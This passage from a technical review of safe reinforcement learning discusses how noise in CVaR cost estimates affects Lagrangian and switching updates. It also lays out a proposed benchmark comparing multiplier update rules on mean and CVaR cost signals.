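Windup and multiplier collapse cannot occur because there is no stored penalty, but noise in the CVaR estimate can still trigger the wrong kind of step. If a cost step moves the policy b times as far as a reward step, the two kinds of step cancel when the estimate exceeds the limit in a share 1/(1 + b) of rounds, and training settles there. With b = 1, half the estimates lie above the limit, so the median estimate equals the limit. For 30 episodes with exponentially distributed costs, the median of the sorted CVaR estimate is about 30.8 when the true value is 33.0. The policy's true CVaR would therefore settle about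 7 per cent above the limit, compared with 4.5 per cent for the plain update. A larger b would correct this, but the right value again depends on the cost distribution.

In the robot-arm experiment, the CVaR estimate fluctuated around the limit during training. Although 98.5 per cent of long-term costs were below the limit of 25, the average of the worst 5 per cent could still be above it. The critic predicts averages over possible futures, which hides part of the tail, and the cost step lowers mean cost rather than CVaR. When Meng and colleagues replaced the CVaR test with a test on average error, the policy's average error rose from 0.032 to 0.041. They did not compare the method with a Lagrangian method, so the experiment cannot show whether switching is better than updating λ.

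Two other methods avoid part of the problem. *SteinGate* (2026) switches to a recovery mode depending on the result of a statistical test based on the Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a sample is from a reference distribution. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC algorithm holds λ fixed within each task, so someone has to choose it beforehand.

### The missing experiment

Sootla and colleagues changed the update while keeping the mean-cost signal, and changed the signal while keeping the plain update. None of the studies above compared multiplier updates on the same CVaR signal. Such an experiment would use one PPO-Lagrangian codebase with the same networks, 30 episodes per round and the same starting seeds throughout.

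The mean and CVaR limits have to be equally tight, which they were not in the Sauté RL comparison. A researcher could train PPO-Lagrangian at a mean limit that clearly lowers the return, measure the CVaR of the resulting policy's cost on fresh episodes, and use that value as the CVaR limit, so that the mean-trained policy is at both limits.

Four versions of the signal would each run with the plain, PI, PID, tilted and capped updates:

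- the mean cost, with gains tuned for it;
- the CVaR of the 30 worst-first sorted episodes, with the same gains;
- the same CVaR estimate, with gains divided by k²;
- the CVaR of 300 extra episodes per round, which only λ uses, with gains divided by k².

In the exponential example, the extra episodes would cut the noise from 7.6 to 2.5 and the excess over the limit from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent, while the policy still learns from the same 30 episodes. The cap could be twice the long-run λ of the plain version with extra episodes, to limit spikes without holding λ too low.

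This makes 20 settings. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of one standard deviation between seeds with 80 per cent power takes about 16 seeds per setting. That is about 320 runs per task, less than twice the total in the BCPPO study.

In every round, each run should record λ, the signal, the number of episodes above the threshold and the size of the penalty gradient. Without the last two, a vanished gradient can look the same as a multiplier that is too small. At regular intervals, the researcher would freeze the policy and estimate its CVaR from fresh episodes, with actions sampled as in training. At α = 0.1, a standard error of 5 per cent requires about 700 episodes if costs are exponential, and about 20,000 if 2 per cent of episodes cost 250 and the rest cost nothing. With 1,000-step episodes, the second case takes about 20 million steps per estimate, so the rare-catastrophe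 task needs short episodes or a very fast simulator.

The tasks should include both kinds of cost, because the predictions differ. Graded costs should mainly produce cycles and a small excess over the limit, and rare catastrophes should produce collapses to λ = 0. The four signals then separate the possible causes:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| CVaR fails with the old gains but works with gains divided by k² | The scale of the signal |
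| CVaR fails with both sets of gains but works with 300 extra episodes | Noise or bias in the estimate for λ |
| CVaR fails even with 300 extra episodes | The tail gradient, or the absence of a suitable λ |
| Mean cost fails as well | The update or the task, regardless of the tail |
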